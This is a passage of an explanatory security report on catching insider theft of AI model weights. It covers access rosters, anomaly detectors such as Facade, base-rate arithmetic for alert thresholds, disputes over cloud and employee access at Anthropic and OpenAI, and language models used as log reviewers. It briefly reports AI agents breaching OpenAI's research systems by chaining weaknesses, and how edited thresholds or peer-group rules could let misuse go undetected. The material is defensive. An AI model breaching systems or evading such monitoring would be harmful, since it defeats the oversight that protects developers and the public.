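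If E is the set of entitled accounts and R the set of accounts belonging to people on the roster, the team needs both differences:

E − R = 17 accounts that can get in but shouldn't

R − E = 0 accounts that should get in but can't

The 17 are first of all a fault in the design of the access system, not a reason to suspect anyone. Somebody nested the evaluation group inside the readers group, perhaps to meet a deadline, and whoever adds a new tester may not know that this also gives the tester access to the weights store. Some of the 17 may not know they have access. Three changes fix nearly all of these cases. An administrator removes access for the two people who moved, on-call engineers get temporary elevation for each shift, and the head of evaluations decides whether testers need to read weights at all. If they do, they go on the roster. If the two service accounts stay, each needs an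 entry with an owner.

The count should also include people one step from access. For example, an administrator of the evaluation tools group can't read weights, but he can add himself to the group and then read them. Tracing these paths by hand is slow. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI uses AI models to search its systems for possible attack paths, including excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. OpenAI described this work after AI agents broke into its research infrastructure by chaining several weaknesses together.

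The comparison itself is cheap enough to run every night, far more often than the six-monthly review in the European Code of Practice.

### When one of the 17 uses the access

The company is at fault when staff hold permissions they don't need, but any use of those permissions needs a closer look. The security team should save the logs, remove the unneeded permissions, and then search the logs back to the date each account gained its extra access. Suppose 14 of the 17 accounts never opened the store. The other three did, and their cases differ a good deal.

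In one case, a researcher moved to a product team in March, and her old script opened the store in May. According to the log, the script runs at the same minute every night and reads the same small file. She needs a message asking her to delete the script. In another case, an on-call engineer's session matches a ticket for a crashed run, so the only fault is that he had a standing permission instead of a temporary one.

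The third is a tester who read a whole checkpoint and has no ticket. Her absence from the roster is weak evidence of misuse, because the company had given her access. Her manager may have asked her to test that model, in which case her role probably belongs on the roster. The reviewer should find out whether the checkpoint relates to her work, where the copy went, and whether anyone had told her not to use the store. If the copy went to a personal device, the reviewer still needs to learn why she made it, since the faulty group explains only how she was able to.

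### Estimating who normally uses what

A developer can list who is allowed to read model weights, but researchers' needs change weekly, so it can't keep such a list for every design document, experiment log and code directory. Software has to estimate who would normally use each of these.

One approach compares people with their peers. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* reports a test on 7,504 users at a large company. The software counted the different machines each user logged in to each hour and flagged counts above the range it expected. A single standard for everyone flagged 1.10% of the counts. Most of the improvement came from allowing for the hour and the day of the week, which cut this to 0.70%. Adding peer groups and the login method lowered it to 0.57% at best. In a test week with 439,689 counts, the flags fell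 from about 4,800 to 2,500.

The data didn't show which logins were attacks, so the test measured only the number of alerts. A detector that never raised an alert would have scored best. The method also counts machines without distinguishing between them, so a product engineer who opened the weights store would add only one to that hour's total.

A different approach is to flag the first time a person uses a particular system. This works for a weights store with 30 regular users, where newcomers are rare, but works badly across a whole network. Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020), in *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, studied logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Of the 76,240 pairs of user and destination computer in their test period, 11,418 had not appeared in the training period. They concluded that flagging every new pair would produce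 far more alerts than anyone could act on.

Their alternative is to predict how likely each new pair is. Poisson matrix factorisation, a method that recommendation systems also use, gives every user and every computer a short list of numbers, 20 each in this study, which the software learns from past logins. To score a pair, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

rate = α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + … + α₂₀β₂₀

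probability of a login = 1 − exp(−rate)

Each user has a set of α values, and each computer has a set of β values. Suppose each set had only two numbers, and the weights store's were (0.5, 0). A training engineer with (2, 0.1) would have a rate of 1.0 and a 63% probability of logging in. A product engineer with (0.05, 2) would have a rate of 0.025 and a 2.5% probability, so her first login would stand out.

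If the product engineer transfers to the training team, estimates based on her old numbers will be wrong. Sanna Passino and colleagues therefore added a term for each combination of a user attribute, such as job title or location, and a computer attribute. If the term for her new job title and the weights store is 0.4, her rate rises to 0.425 and the probability to 35% on her first day, as long as her personnel record is up to date.

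Accuracy here is the chance that a login pair that really occurred scores higher than a random pair that did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For new pairs of user and destination computer, the score was about 0.95 with or without the extra attributes. The attributes mattered more for predicting which computer a person would log in from, where they raised the score from 0.90 to 0.95 for new pairs and from 0.73 to 0.93 for new users. Job title was the most useful user attribute.

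These predictions are good but would still produce many alerts. Flagging only the least expected 1% of the 11,418 new pairs gives 114 cases, and an unexpected login often just means someone has started a new piece of work.

### Google's test with 15 pretend thieves

The best public evidence from a large company is *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 to find staff opening things they would not be expected to open. The detector represents each person by the people they meet, exchange code reviews with, or share a manager or cost centre with, and each document or system by the people who have used it before. Two neural networks turn these descriptions into lists of numbers, and the further apart the lists are, the more suspicious the access.

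Google had too few real thefts to train on. The engineers instead made false examples by pairing one employee's colleagues with a document that another employee had opened, and trained the model to tell these from real accesses. They proved that a model trained perfectly in this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(resource given the person's colleagues) / P(resource)

Suppose one in 1,000 accesses across the company is to the checkpoint store. If the rate among people who work with training engineers is one in 50, the lift is 20. If the rate among people who work with sales staff is one in 100,000, the lift is 0.01, and the model should give their access a much higher suspicion score. Lift is relative to the company-wide rate, so access to a system doesn't look suspicious merely because the system is rarely used.

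In a test, 15 Google employees used their ordinary logins to act as thieves for two weeks. Some looked for information on AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Nobody told them which files to open, and company policy barred them from taking anything out.

The paper's headline figure is a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, which is the share of innocent activity flagged. At that rate, the model found one of the 980 recorded attack events. Google's data contained about 10 billion events a year, so analysts would still have to review roughly 80 a day. Finding attack events from three of the four kinds of target would take about 2,700 reviews a day.

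Google therefore ranked people instead, adding up the different kinds of unusual access each person had made over seven days. Analysts auditing ten people a day for two weeks, about 140 audits in total, would have caught three or four of the 15 attackers, assuming they recognised every attacker they audited. This is useful for a company of over 100,000 employees, but the audits would still have missed at least 11 attackers.

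Kantchelian and colleagues also report that in its first weeks Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected. They don't give a number, but this is some evidence that alerts catch misuse that never becomes public. They acknowledge that Facade can't detect people misusing files that belong to their own work, which describes most of Ding's copying.

Google updates each person's list of colleagues every day, and a year-old model detected the attacks about as well as a new one. Transfers can still cause errors, because the manager in a person's record may change at once while their meetings and code reviews reflect the old team for a while. Early work on the new team may therefore look unusual, while visits to the old team's files look normal. The researcher's forgotten script would probably score as harmless because she is one of the store's past users, and only the roster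 shows that she should have stopped using it.

Access to a new project's files can look unusual because nobody has used them before. Facade therefore ignores the first access to any resource. It also discards high scores when several people with similar colleagues open similar things at about the same time, as a new team does. That rule could help two thieves on the same team avoid detection. Google accepts this risk because it assumes that corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one. Two-party control relies on the same assumption.

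A small developer can't directly apply these results. Ten audits a day cover about 0.01% of Google's workforce, and the same share of 400 operators would be one audit every 25 days. A small developer can audit more often than that, but it has far less history to learn from.

### Contractors, cloud staff and outside evaluators

A roster that lists only employees will miss other people who can reach the same systems. For example, outside vendors had vetted the contractors who used Anthropic's models beyond their assigned work. Each contractor's entry should name the vendor, an employee responsible for the access, and the date the access ends automatically.

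Staff at cloud companies are harder to list. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, started a dispute about them. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, the company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights and extract them. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He thought Anthropic's choice broke the policy as written, though he did not think it especially reckless.

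Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in its cloud environments as elsewhere. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He argued that people with authorised access form a natural category regardless of who employs them, and he doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft.

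Habryka had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that counting partners' staff would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights. He later explained that he had meant people with authorised access, and that the promise still covered partner staff who could physically reach the machines without authorisation. He was not sure why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights".

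Habryka counted everyone who could reach the machines, while Karnofsky counted people with permission to use the weights. The 47 accounts and the 30 names differ in a similar way. The policy's wording fits Habryka's count better, but that reading also weakens the promise because it excludes more people. Karnofsky's reading makes the promise stronger and harder to keep, since Anthropic has to stop technicians who can touch the hardware. Another participant argued that well-built cloud systems already stop such technicians, citing an Amazon design that gives the company's own staff no route to customers' data. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

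The text they argued over has since changed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. The practical problem remains, because the developer's logs won't show a technician reading a machine's memory. A developer can require its cloud provider to keep a list of people who can access the machines and to report each visit and administrator session, but it would still be relying on the provider's records.

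Outside evaluators who work inside a developer also need named entries, with a written scope and an end date. Peer comparisons are likely to flag them constantly, because they read across many projects and have no ordinary team. The developer has a conflict of interest too, because it monitors the people assessing it. If staff question an evaluator after every unusual query, the evaluator may avoid the subjects that most need checking. Alerts about evaluators should therefore go to someone outside the teams under assessment, and the evaluator's own organisation should receive a copy.

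### The dispute over broad access at OpenAI

Flagging access by people outside the named roles can't work where nearly everyone is allowed in. In November 2026, a Reuters report carried by NDTV described concerns about broad access at OpenAI, citing five people familiar with its practices. OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone who could open it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Much of the research documentation had been on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The five said that employees had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security.

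The case for openness is that researchers often make progress by seeing what other teams have tried. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. Competition adds pressure to move quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote of AI leaders that it is "more important to them to move fast than to be secure".

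Broad access has become more dangerous as AI has improved. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Broad access also lets a thief reach more with one stolen login. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach internal systems, including the repository.

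OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one lacks some of its code, critical details of its models, and the weights. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and invested heavily in defence against insiders and outside attackers. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI later announced another internal security sprint, with researchers from the firm Cathedral Systems testing its defences. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* includes the post.

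Both accounts can be true, because a shared repository without weights can still reveal how a company trains its models, and some of what the five described concerns past practice. OpenAI had also already tried stricter separation. In July 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting", which let only people formally admitted to a project see or discuss it. The practice frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

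Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found strong agreement among experts that protecting research know-how requires compartments. Whether they stressed security or disruption, the experts mostly accepted that strict compartments are disruptive and that the security need is real. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

The RAND team's worked example suggests a way to share information without giving full access. A data researcher needs to know how a training method's efficiency depends on the data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At the third of RAND's five security levels, a member of the training team instead writes a summary that answers her question without revealing the method. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between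 those two compartments. The researcher can still do her job, though she has to wait for the summary.

An internal AI assistant that can read every compartment may undo this separation by giving a researcher material she couldn't open herself. The assistant should search only what the person asking is allowed to see. Even that limit might not stop searches about meetings like those prosecutors attribute to Alfozan.

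Broad access also weakens the software meant to compensate for the lack of a roster. Facade ignores any resource that more than 2,000 different people use in a day, on the assumption that company-wide material matters little for security. At a large developer, one shared repository could exceed that limit and still contain valuable secrets. A company with such a repository should log which directories each person reads and treat each directory as a separate resource. The software could then detect a product engineer opening the training code for the first time, even though the whole company has permission to read it.

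## Setting the threshold for an investigation

Checking staff access against a roster, an approved time window or colleagues' access flags many more honest people than thieves. A developer therefore has to decide how much evidence justifies each response, from reviewing the logs to holding a formal interview. The investigation threshold is the level of evidence at which an alert becomes a case about a person. The right threshold depends first on how common misuse is, because when misuse is rare, even a detector that does well in a test can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert.

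### Why accurate detectors raise mostly false alerts

The hypothetical developer's 400 operators work 20,800 person-weeks a year, ignoring holidays. If two of those weeks contain misuse, the base rate (the chance that a week picked at random contains misuse) is about 0.01%. Nobody knows the true number of weeks with misuse, and two is probably too high for most companies.

Bayes' rule then gives a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that turn out to be real misuse:

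precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate, D is the share of misuse weeks that the detector flags, and F, the false-positive rate, is the share of innocent weeks that it flags.

Even a detector that catches 80% of misuse and flags only 1% of innocent weeks would raise mostly false alerts. In an average year it would flag 1.6 of the two misuse weeks and 208 innocent ones, so about 0.8% of its 210 alerts would be real. A stricter rule might catch 50% of misuse and flag 0.05% of innocent weeks. It would raise about 11 alerts a year, of which one, or 9%, would be real.

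These results depend heavily on the guess of two.

| Misuse weeks in a year | Precision with 80% detection, 1% false positives | Precision with 50% detection, 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (one every five years) | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 49% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against fraud with faked video and audio, recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates like this one, because defenders rarely know the actual rate. In its example, one defence's precision varied more than tenfold.

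Cutting false positives helps precision much more than catching extra thieves. If the 80% detector caught every thief, its precision would rise only from 0.8% to about 1%. If it flagged a tenth as many innocent weeks, its precision would be 7%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that searches logs for attacks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. He treated every ten records as one event. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on no more than one event in 100,000. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Several detectors that researchers had tested by then, now long obsolete, raised between ten and a thousand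 times too many false alarms to meet his standard.

The network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded in other fields but rarely in detecting intrusions. A bad product recommendation does little harm, whereas a false alarm takes up an expert's time and a missed attack can be very damaging. They added that a detector trained on normal activity reports only that something is unusual, and a person still has to work out what it means. Both problems apply to monitoring staff, where the unusual activity also belongs to a named colleague.

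A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. With 400 operators, flagging 1% of person-weeks produces four alerts a week. The 1% cut-off on the rarity of login times produced 80 a week because it applied to each session, and each operator had 20 sessions a week. Buyers and auditors should ask whether a quoted rate is a percentage of sessions, person-weeks or something else.

A developer can raise precision without improving the detector by watching fewer people more closely. The 30 people on the weights roster together work 1,560 weeks a year. If one of the two misuse weeks is theirs, the 80% detector would raise about 16 alerts about them, and about 5% of those would be real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly suggests running fraud checks only at high-value decisions.

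### Combining signals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal points to misuse. It is the share of weeks with misuse in which the signal appears, divided by the share of weeks without misuse in which it appears. If staff use elevated access after its time window has closed in 40% of weeks with misuse and 2% of weeks without, that signal has a ratio of 20. If they log in at an unusual hour in 40% of weeks with misuse and 4% of weeks without, the ratio is 10.

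To combine signals, a reviewer multiplies their ratios by the starting odds, meaning the chance of misuse divided by the chance of innocence:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂

At the hypothetical developer, the starting odds of misuse are 2 to 20,798, or about 1 to 10,400. Late use raises the chance of misuse to about 0.2%. A rare hour in the same week raises it to about 1.9%, so about 98% of weeks with both signals involve no misuse.

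Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signals don't tend to occur together for some ordinary reason. On-call work can cause both, since an engineer who repairs a crashed run at night may log in at a rare hour and run past her window. Suppose that a third of the innocent weeks with late use also contain a rare hour, and that the share among misuse weeks is still 40%. The rare hour then multiplies the odds of misuse by only 1.2, and the chance of misuse is about 0.23%. Treating the signals as independent would overstate that chance eightfold. This is another reason to count a rare hour only when no shift or ticket explains it.

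Evidence with a ratio below one lowers the chance of misuse. Suppose that, among weeks with both signals, a ticket raised by an automatic crash alarm is present in 90% of innocent weeks but only 10% of misuse weeks. The ticket's ratio is one-ninth, which would reduce the chance of misuse from 1.9% to about 0.2%.

A developer can estimate how often a signal appears in innocent weeks by counting it in old logs, since nearly all logged weeks are innocent. It has to guess how often the signal appears in misuse weeks, because it has few or no known cases. A ratio of 10 between the misuse and innocent rates is probably too high for activity at a rare hour, since the old sabotage cases suggested a ratio nearer 3 for after-hours work.

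Reaching even odds of misuse would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,400, which few sets of weak signals can provide. One strong signal can raise the odds much more than several weak ones. If unapproved copying of weights to a personal drive occurs in 30% of misuse weeks and one in 10,000 innocent weeks, its likelihood ratio is 3,000, and it alone raises the chance of misuse to 22%.

Requiring several signals before raising an alert may not spare honest staff if the developer also wants to catch nearly every thief. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models an organisation that plants decoys and flags insiders who keep touching them. With the same decoys, making suspicion build up through three stages led to fewer false flags but made malicious insiders harder to catch. Getting back to 99% detection took so many more decoys that the reduction in false flags disappeared. In the three-stage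 model, an honest insider's chance of a false flag ranged from 0.3%, with two decoys over a short period, to more than 99.99%, with ten decoys, a longer period and more accidental contact. A developer that requires two signals, and then loosens both because it is missing thieves, could likewise lose the reduction in false flags.

### Weighing a check against the loss

Precision alone doesn't determine whether an alert deserves attention. A check is worth making when the chance of misuse, multiplied by the loss that the check could avoid, exceeds the cost of the check:

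act if p × L > C, so the threshold is p = C / L

Suppose a thorough review of the records costs $5,000, about four days of a skilled reviewer's time. If the review could prevent a loss of $1 million, it is worth doing when the chance of misuse is above 0.5%. If it could prevent a loss of $50 million, the threshold is 0.01%.

The avoidable loss is usually much less than the value of the weights, because a check can only limit later damage if the files have already left the company. If checks catch a thief in time in only one case in ten, a $50 million theft counts as an avoidable loss of $5 million, and the threshold rises to 0.1%.

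Steps that affect a person need a fuller rule, because they harm someone if the suspicion is wrong. If H is that harm in money, the threshold becomes

p = (C + H) / (L + H)

The harm to an innocent colleague has no market price, so any figure for H is a judgement. But leaving H out amounts to setting it at zero. The table uses $150,000.

| Step | Cost to the company | Harm if the person is innocent | Threshold if the step avoids $1 million | Threshold if it avoids $50 million |
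|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check records the company already holds | $5,000 | Close to zero | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Open a case, with interviews and a suspension | $50,000 | $150,000 | 17% | 0.4% |

The last figure, 0.4%, is too low because it assumes that opening a case prevents the whole loss. At that threshold, a company would suspend about 250 innocent people for every thief. Closing the session stops any copying at once, and the records check would usually reveal a real theft within days. The calculation should count only the loss that a case prevents beyond those cheaper steps. If that is $1 million of the $50 million, the threshold goes back to 17%. So a developer can check records on slight evidence but should interview or suspend someone only on much stronger evidence. A records check does intrude on staff, since someone reads a colleague's working history, but nobody has to answer an accusation.

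Even for records checks, the rule needs a limit when the possible loss is very large. A threshold of 0.01% is close to the base rate, so it would nearly justify a $5,000 check on every operator every week, which would cost $104 million a year. The developer would run out of reviewers long before that.

A team considering a looser threshold should calculate the precision of the alerts it would add, because a detector's average precision can be high enough even when those extra alerts aren't worth checking. With $1 million at stake, the 80% detector's average precision of 0.8% is above the 0.5% needed to justify checking. But suppose its 210 alerts include the 11 from the strict rule. The other 198 would cost about $990,000 to check and would reveal 0.6 more misuse weeks a year, worth $600,000. Their precision is only 0.3%, so the developer should use the strict rule. With $50 million at stake,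 the extra checks would easily pay for themselves.

### Which events open a review

The hypothetical developer could turn these calculations into a table so that reviewers don't have to do any sums. In deciding these cases, the developer also defines "atypical use", which NIST's control leaves to each organisation.

| Response | Events | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always open a review | Someone gains a permission on the weights store that no approved request explains | Honest work almost never produces this if the approval system works |
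| Always open a review | Someone copies weights to a laptop, a personal account or another unapproved destination | The loss is large and the company can't undo it |
| Always open a review | Someone reads weights while off the roster, or starts a new copy after the window has closed | Either the person or the control needs correcting |
| Always open a review | Someone switches off logging or a safety filter without an approved change | Later misuse would leave no trace |
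| Count only in combination | A rare login hour that no shift or ticket explains | Honest people do this often |
| Count only in combination | A first visit to a system that close colleagues don't use | New projects cause most of these |
| Count only in combination | A resignation | It matters only alongside something like a large recent transfer |
| Only log | An idle session that stays open after its window | The store should have closed it |
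| Only log | A rare hour that a shift and an independent alarm explain | The evidence favours innocence |

Events in the middle group trigger a review when their combined ratio is high enough. With $1 million at stake, the 0.5% threshold corresponds to a combined ratio of about 52. Late use of an ordinary system (ratio 20) and an unexplained rare hour (ratio 10) would together exceed that. If a crash caused both, their combined ratio would be 24, which is too low. With $5 million at stake, the required ratio is only about 10, so an unexplained rare hour would be roughly enough by itself.

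An event in the top group triggers an investigation without a second signal, because some serious lapses produce only one. *OrgForge-IT* includes a careless employee whose only lapse is leaving a password or access key in notes attached to shared code. The reviewing software in that test escalated people only after two signals, so it could never escalate him, and the benchmark needs a separate scan for lapses like his.

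Opening a review does not imply guilt, because an administrator may have granted the unexplained permission during an outage and forgotten to record it. The reviewer reads the combined record and either closes the alert with a written reason, reports a fault to the engineers, or, if there is enough evidence, opens a case about a person.

### Reviewers' time, back-tests and planted tests

At four days per check, the 210 alerts from the 80% detector would take 840 days a year, nearly the full time of four reviewers. The strict rule's 11 alerts would take about 46 days. Researchers often account for limited reviewer time in their tests by setting an investigation budget. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes this budget as a cut-off that fixes how many alerts reach an analyst. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025)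 summarises an earlier method that found 60% of malicious insiders with a budget of 0.1%. If that result carried over to the hypothetical developer, reviewers would check 21 person-weeks of staff activity a year and find, on average, 1.2 of the two that contain misuse.

A fixed alert budget sends reviewers the same number of alerts in a quiet month as in a bad one, so events that always open a review should not count toward it. If the queue still grows, the team should raise a threshold and record the decision. Leaving alerts unread for weeks also reduces how many get reviewed, but without anyone having decided to do so.

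Axelsson warned that low precision would teach a security officer to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate in full. He took 50% false alarms as the most an officer could tolerate, and thought even that was optimistic. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device at that rate. The strict rule's precision of 9% is poor by that standard, and its reviewers will see about ten innocent people for every thief.

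A back-test runs a proposed rule over past logs and counts the alerts it would have raised. Since nearly all past activity was innocent, this gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The team should choose the threshold using the first nine months of a year and test it on the last three, because a rule will look better on the logs it was fitted to than on new ones. Even a rule that raises no alerts in 20,800 person-weeks could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.014%, or three alerts a year. The team should also check which staff the alerts flag, because a rule that mostly flags engineers who cover nights is mainly detecting their shift pattern.

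A back-test can't measure how many thieves a rule would catch, so the developer needs planted tests. A few trusted employees, with written permission, copy a dummy checkpoint to an outside drive, use a forgotten permission or read files slowly over several weeks. The reviewers don't know which alerts are tests. If the system catches 16 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Employees who play thieves may also behave differently from real thieves.

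Planted tests also keep reviewers attentive. If the strict rule catches half of twelve tests a year, they would add about six alerts to its 11, and about 40% of all its alerts would involve something a reviewer ought to find. The team should also plant innocent cases that look bad, such as a real night repair with a missing ticket, to check whether reviewers are too quick to blame people.

### Who may change a threshold

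Anyone who can edit a threshold can hide misuse without touching a log. An insider might raise the limit on transfer sizes from 50 gigabytes to 5 terabytes on Friday and put it back on Monday. The head of the insider-risk team could propose changes, and the general counsel, who already receives alerts about that team's accounts, could approve them. Each change needs a reason, a test of the old and new values on past data, and an end date if it is temporary. The software should keep every earlier version of the threshold so a reviewer can see which one applied on the day of an alert.

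The developer should not exempt named people from a rule, including executives. If a rule keeps flagging someone for legitimate work, it should be changed to exempt that type of work. Nobody should change a rule while a case that depends on it is open. The developer can tell staff what kinds of activity it monitors without publishing the exact thresholds, which would show a thief how much they could take each day without being flagged.

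Anyone proposing a change that reduces the workload should state how much more misuse the company expects to miss. In the example, moving from the 80% detector to the strict rule saves about 800 days of work a year and raises the expected number of missed weeks of misuse from 0.4 to 1. An executive can reasonably accept that trade, but the reviewers shouldn't have to make it informally by skimming.

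### Results on simulated companies and real networks

Most published results on detecting insiders come from a dataset that Carnegie Mellon's CERT researchers described in 2013. It contains the logins, emails, file access, web visits and device use of an imaginary company. One version, r5.2, covers 2,000 employees over 18 months, including 99 who leak data, steal intellectual property or sabotage systems. Li and colleagues compared several detectors on an earlier version, r4.2. They capped the innocent records at fewer than 20,000, which made misuse far more common than in a real company. The last column of the table below uses the hypothetical developer's base rate instead.

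| Detector | Misuse caught | False positives | Precision in the test | Precision with 2 misuse weeks in 20,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 71.5% | 33.5% | 68.4% | 0.02% |
| LAN | 88.6% | 14.2% | 87.6% | 0.06% |
| Audit-LLM | 95.8% | 3.7% | 94.3% | 0.25% |
| RedChronos | 98.7% | 2.2% | 93.3% | 0.43% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the tests judged log records rather than whole weeks. But it shows how a detector with 93% precision in a paper could be used at a company and have more than 99 in 100 of its alerts be false. *Signal Decomposition* criticises earlier CERT studies for reporting measures that hide this, and recommends plotting precision against the share of misuse caught.

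The CERT data may also be too easy. According to *OrgForge-IT*, existing detectors averaged 0.99 on it, where 1 means catching all the misuse and flagging nothing else. They averaged 0.83 on the logs from *Chimera* (2025), in which AI agents simulate both ordinary staff and insiders.

Real logs are scarcer. The Los Alamos studies from 2017 and 2020 used logs from a working network, but they mainly tested how well a model predicts ordinary logins. Sanna Passino and colleagues used an accuracy score that does not depend on how rare misuse is, so precision cannot be calculated from it. These results are now mostly of historical interest, and much of the newer work uses language models.

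### Language models as log reviewers

A language model can read logs without first training on examples of theft, which most developers don't have. RedChronos, built for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, asks several models whether a log record is malicious and takes a weighted vote. Models that have done better on precision, detection and false positives get more weight, and those scoring below 80 out of 100 get none. A model also rewrites the instructions over several rounds, after seeing which records the previous version misjudged. Li and colleagues used 4,000 records from CERT r4.2 for these rewrites, which probably inflates the results on that dataset.

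Given identical instructions on version r4.2 of the dataset, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 2.2% of innocent records and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 64.4%. A third model flagged 16.3% on r4.2 and 1.9% on r5.2, although both versions simulate the same kind of company. A developer therefore can't rely on a published false-positive rate and has to measure its own. At Xiaohongshu, RedChronos cut the number of log samples that security staff had to analyse by about 90%, but Li and colleagues don't report how many threats, if any, were in the samples that staff no longer read.

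*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) uses two models. The first reads ten events at a time and scores them for 17 risks, such as unusual hours or use of USB drives. The second reads the scores in order and labels each group of events innocent or malicious. On r5.2, the best version caught 94.5% of the malicious groups with a precision of 48.6%. But 46% of the groups in the test were malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 46%. The figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the innocent groups, which gives an alert a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

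This was a hard test, because all the innocent events came from the 99 insiders' own records, close to the time of their misuse. Alghamdi and colleagues state that precision would be lower on ordinary activity, where misuse is rarer. They also found that when one model did both jobs, showing it similar past activity by the same person cut false positives from 4,490 to 3,447 out of 5,161, though the model also caught less misuse.

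Few tests come near a realistic base rate. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), 1% of the simulated log messages were insider threats, about 100 times the rate assumed here. Even at that rate, a model that caught every threat but flagged 10% of the innocent messages would have a precision of only about 9%.

Models can also sort alerts raised by other software, among which real threats are less rare. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 100 alerts about network traffic, half of them real. It recognised all 50 real alerts and dismissed 46 of the 50 false ones. If it did as well on the strict rule's 11 alerts a year, it would pass on the real one and about 0.8 of the false ones, raising precision from 9% to about 55%. It is far from certain that it would do as well, because the test alerts concerned attacks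 on networks, not colleagues with valid logins.

Larger tests of the same kind have given worse results. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before it closed an alert or sent it to an analyst. It missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising its reasoning was used.

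The model's search records showed that it treated an empty result as evidence of innocence, although it may only have searched in the wrong place. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, against 30.3% when at least one search returned records. This mistake could be worse for staff access, because a missing log also produces an empty result. In one design, asking the model to review its own decisions corrected 16 errors but introduced 79.

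Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that demands more evidence for closing an alert than for sending it to an analyst. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion, another challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge either decides or asks for more searches. The judge can close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other designs.

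The design is sensible, but the test was easier than it looks. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the innocent ones, so a one-line rule that escalated those two types would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Insider cases are harder to separate, since a thief and an honest engineer set off the same alerts.

*OrgForge-IT* is closer to that problem. It had ten models review 51 days of records from a simulated company with three problem employees, though the main scores excluded the careless one. Eight of the models got the same score for their final verdicts, but before any misuse began, most of them wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. A developer that compared only the verdict scores would have missed this difference.

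In the simulation, an insider tricks a colleague called Chris over the phone and gets into his account. All ten models connected the call with the strange login, but the same eight still labelled Chris, the victim, suspicious or a likely threat. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because the strange session used a kind of device and a login method that he never used, and his normal sessions continued at the same time. A model's verdict should therefore never be the only reason to open a case about a person. The model's instructions should require it to compare the session with the account holder's usual devices and to consider whether someone else was using the account.

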